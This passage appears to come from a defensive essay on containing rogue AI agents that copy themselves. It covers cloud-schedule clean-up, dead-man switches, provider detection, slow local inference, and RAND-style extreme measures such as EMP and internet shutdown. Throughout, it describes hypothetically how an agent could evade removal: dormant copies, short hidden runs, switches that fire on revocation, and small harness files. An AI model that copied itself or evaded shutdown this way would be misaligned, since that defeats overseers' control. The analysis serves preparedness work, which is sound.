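GraphLattice gives similar advice in its exercise on a malicious Google Cloud schedule. Responders delete the job, then restrict or replace the identity it ran under, so that a re-created job would have no useful permissions. Blocking the address the job calls is not enough, because an intruder could point the job at a different one. Responders can check the account's logs to see who created the job, and may find unapproved jobs by comparing the account's jobs with the organisation's own inventory. GraphLattice also recommends checking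 every past run, because a job that went unnoticed for months could have done damage each time it ran.

The main drawback of this order is that the agent is still running during the first step. It might notice that its schedules are disappearing and create new ones, or copy itself elsewhere. Responders can reduce this risk by first revoking its permission to create schedules and machines. They can also cut its network connection, but this could set off a dead-man switch or cause an auto-scaling group to replace the machine. If the agent is spreading and they have no reason to suspect a switch, isolating it at once is probably better.

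Some dead-man switches require responders to take these steps in a different order. If cancelling a token would fire the switch, as with the August 2026 variant of Shai-Hulud, responders have to remove the switch before they revoke any keys. If losing contact would fire it, they have to leave the connection in place until they have found the watcher. They may not know which kind they face, or whether there is one. Examining the agent's scripts before taking visible action would help, as long as the agent wasn't causing serious harm in the meantime.

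### What a cloud provider can see

A developer that hosts its own model receives every request to it and can close an account that a rogue agent is using. But if the agent runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, the model's developer gets no information about it. The cloud provider has records of when the machine started, the schedule that started it, the GPUs it uses and the amount of data it transfers. The provider can also compare accounts. One unfamiliar GPU machine in a customer's account may not be suspicious, but the same disk image starting in 40 unrelated accounts on the same night would be.

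The provider normally doesn't know whether a new model server is a rogue agent or an engineer's experiment, and often only the account's owner can say. Encryption may also prevent the provider from reading the disk. Detection therefore works best if the provider can ask the owner about an unusual launch and the developer can help identify the model. These organisations would need to set up contacts and procedures beforehand, because a copy might run for only a few hours.

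Starting a large model is much easier to notice than storing one. The launch requires scarce GPUs and appears in the provider's records, and the weights then fill most of the GPUs' memory. A stored copy produces none of this activity, and a 119-gigabyte copy is only about 0.01% of the data in a company with a petabyte (a million gigabytes). An hour on two H100s costs slightly less than storing the copy for a month, so for a short run the launch record is a better clue than the bill.

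Air and colleagues give four reasons why self-copying agents are hard to detect. Their agents transferred weights in several ways and set up each copy differently. Large transfers and GPU servers are also routine in companies that work with AI. Each new copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations typically took 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to figures they cite from the security company Mandiant.

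Restarting a dormant copy needs no transfer, so the agent avoids the first problem entirely. The varied set-ups and the legitimate activity around them would still make the copy hard to recognise. Speed matters less, since restarting one copy doesn't by itself create more. But a copy that ran for six hours a month could easily finish each run before anybody investigated. Its launch records would remain, so responders who checked them could still find the trigger before the next run.

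None of this helps when the copy runs on hardware outside the cloud. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes running Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, on one Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The computer keeps most of the model on its internal drive and reads the parts it needs for each token. The fastest version takes 1.87 seconds per token, or about 31 minutes for 1,000 tokens and 52 hours for 100,000.

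No cloud provider would have a record of this. The computer's owner might notice, since the model would fill about 1.4 terabytes of the drive and the machine would run heavily for days. So starting a large model is easy to notice mainly when it has to run at a useful speed. An agent that could tolerate running very slowly would have more places to restart, though few home computers have enough memory and storage.

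### Keeping containment in place

The response to a very large incident would involve governments as well as companies. Gruetzemacher divides this response into two steps. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Threat neutralisation then removes the AI, and has to be complete before responders relax containment. Gruetzemacher argues that reconnecting everything before then "essentially resets the clock" to the conditions before containment.

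The argument is convincing for dormant copies, because cutting a data centre's power leaves its schedules and start-up tasks on disk, ready to run when the power returns. Gruetzemacher recommends bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for checks, and suggests that data centres may need one designed for loss-of-control incidents. To prevent unattended restarts, this mode would have to start each machine without running its schedules and start-up tasks, so that responders could inspect them first.

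The rule is much easier to follow in a small incident. A company can keep a few GPU servers off for a week at modest cost. A national network shutdown would disrupt hospitals, food supplies and payments, so officials would be under pressure to end it long before they could be sure no copies remained. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin while the AI is contained but not removed, although recovery would then be harder. The only sure methods in the paper are to maintain some containment indefinitely or to replace the affected infrastructure, and Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would choose either unless the damage was close to existential.

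Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three extreme measures against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation, and considered only measures that might work globally and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and the damage to any device depends partly on whether it is switched on. Other countries might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack. Vermeer also points out that an AI might recover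 from backed-up systems. Dormant copies pose the same problem, because a disk in a cupboard could survive a pulse that destroyed much of the power grid.

Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet. The United States might try to disable the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of their 12 operators are based there. Most name lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could at best contain a rogue AI, and that responders would have to remove it by other means, without the internet to coordinate their work.

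A network shutdown could even be counterproductive against dormant copies. It would not stop a scheduled restart on a machine that already held the weights, and it would block the regular signals that keep some dead-man switches from triggering. Watchers in many countries might then start their copies at about the same time. Those copies couldn't reach one another during the shutdown, but they would be running when the connection returned.

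The third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up computing resources, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Digital vermin might keep a dormant copy from finding a free GPU, but wouldn't delete its files. A hunter/killer could delete them, but Vermeer doubts that people could build one that is both controllable and strong enough to defeat the rogue AI. That matters less for a dormant copy, which can't resist, so an ordinary search tool with access to the disk could delete it.

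Vermeer finds none of the three likely to be reliable and recommends prevention and advance planning. Gruetzemacher reaches similar conclusions about planning, but the two papers are not fully independent, since Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's before publication. Other RAND work concentrates on preparation. According to Gruetzemacher, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises readiness within organisations and coordination between them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

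These extreme measures would be disproportionate for most incidents involving a dormant copy. Gruetzemacher's lowest response class covers any incident that responders can contain within one data centre, which would normally include a forgotten schedule in a company's cloud account.

### Storage that nobody can search

After any clean-up, responders could never prove that they had deleted every copy, because nobody can search all private storage. That storage includes home computers, phones, encrypted backups and unplugged drives, some of them in countries whose authorities may not cooperate.

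Responders can't be certain they have found every copy, but a missed file can restart unattended only if a trigger also survived and can reach both the file and suitable hardware. Files on a disconnected drive, for example, can't run until someone connects it. Removing the triggers that responders can find, and closing the accounts that other triggers depend on, makes many undiscovered files harmless unless a person or another agent runs them.

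The objection is stronger when the trigger is also in private storage. A home gaming computer might hold a moderate-sized model and a start-up task that runs it. A cloud provider would have no record of either, and a company's investigators would have no right to search the machine. The owner might notice the computer slowing down, and antivirus software might remove the start-up task if its makers had learned to recognise it. Otherwise the copy could restart at every boot until the owner reset or replaced the machine.

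The usefulness of a search also depends on the model. If a rogue agent stole a developer's private weights, any copy outside the developer's systems is suspicious, and responders can look for files that match the originals. An altered or encrypted copy wouldn't match, but its size might still draw attention. With an open-weight model such as Qwen, many computers hold the same files for legitimate reasons, so finding them doesn't show that a rogue agent put them there. Deleting them achieves little because anyone can download them again. Responders would do better to look for the harness, the memory files and the agent's credentials. These might total only 10 megabytes, which makes them harder to find than the weights, but without them the restarted model would lack the rogue agent's task and access.
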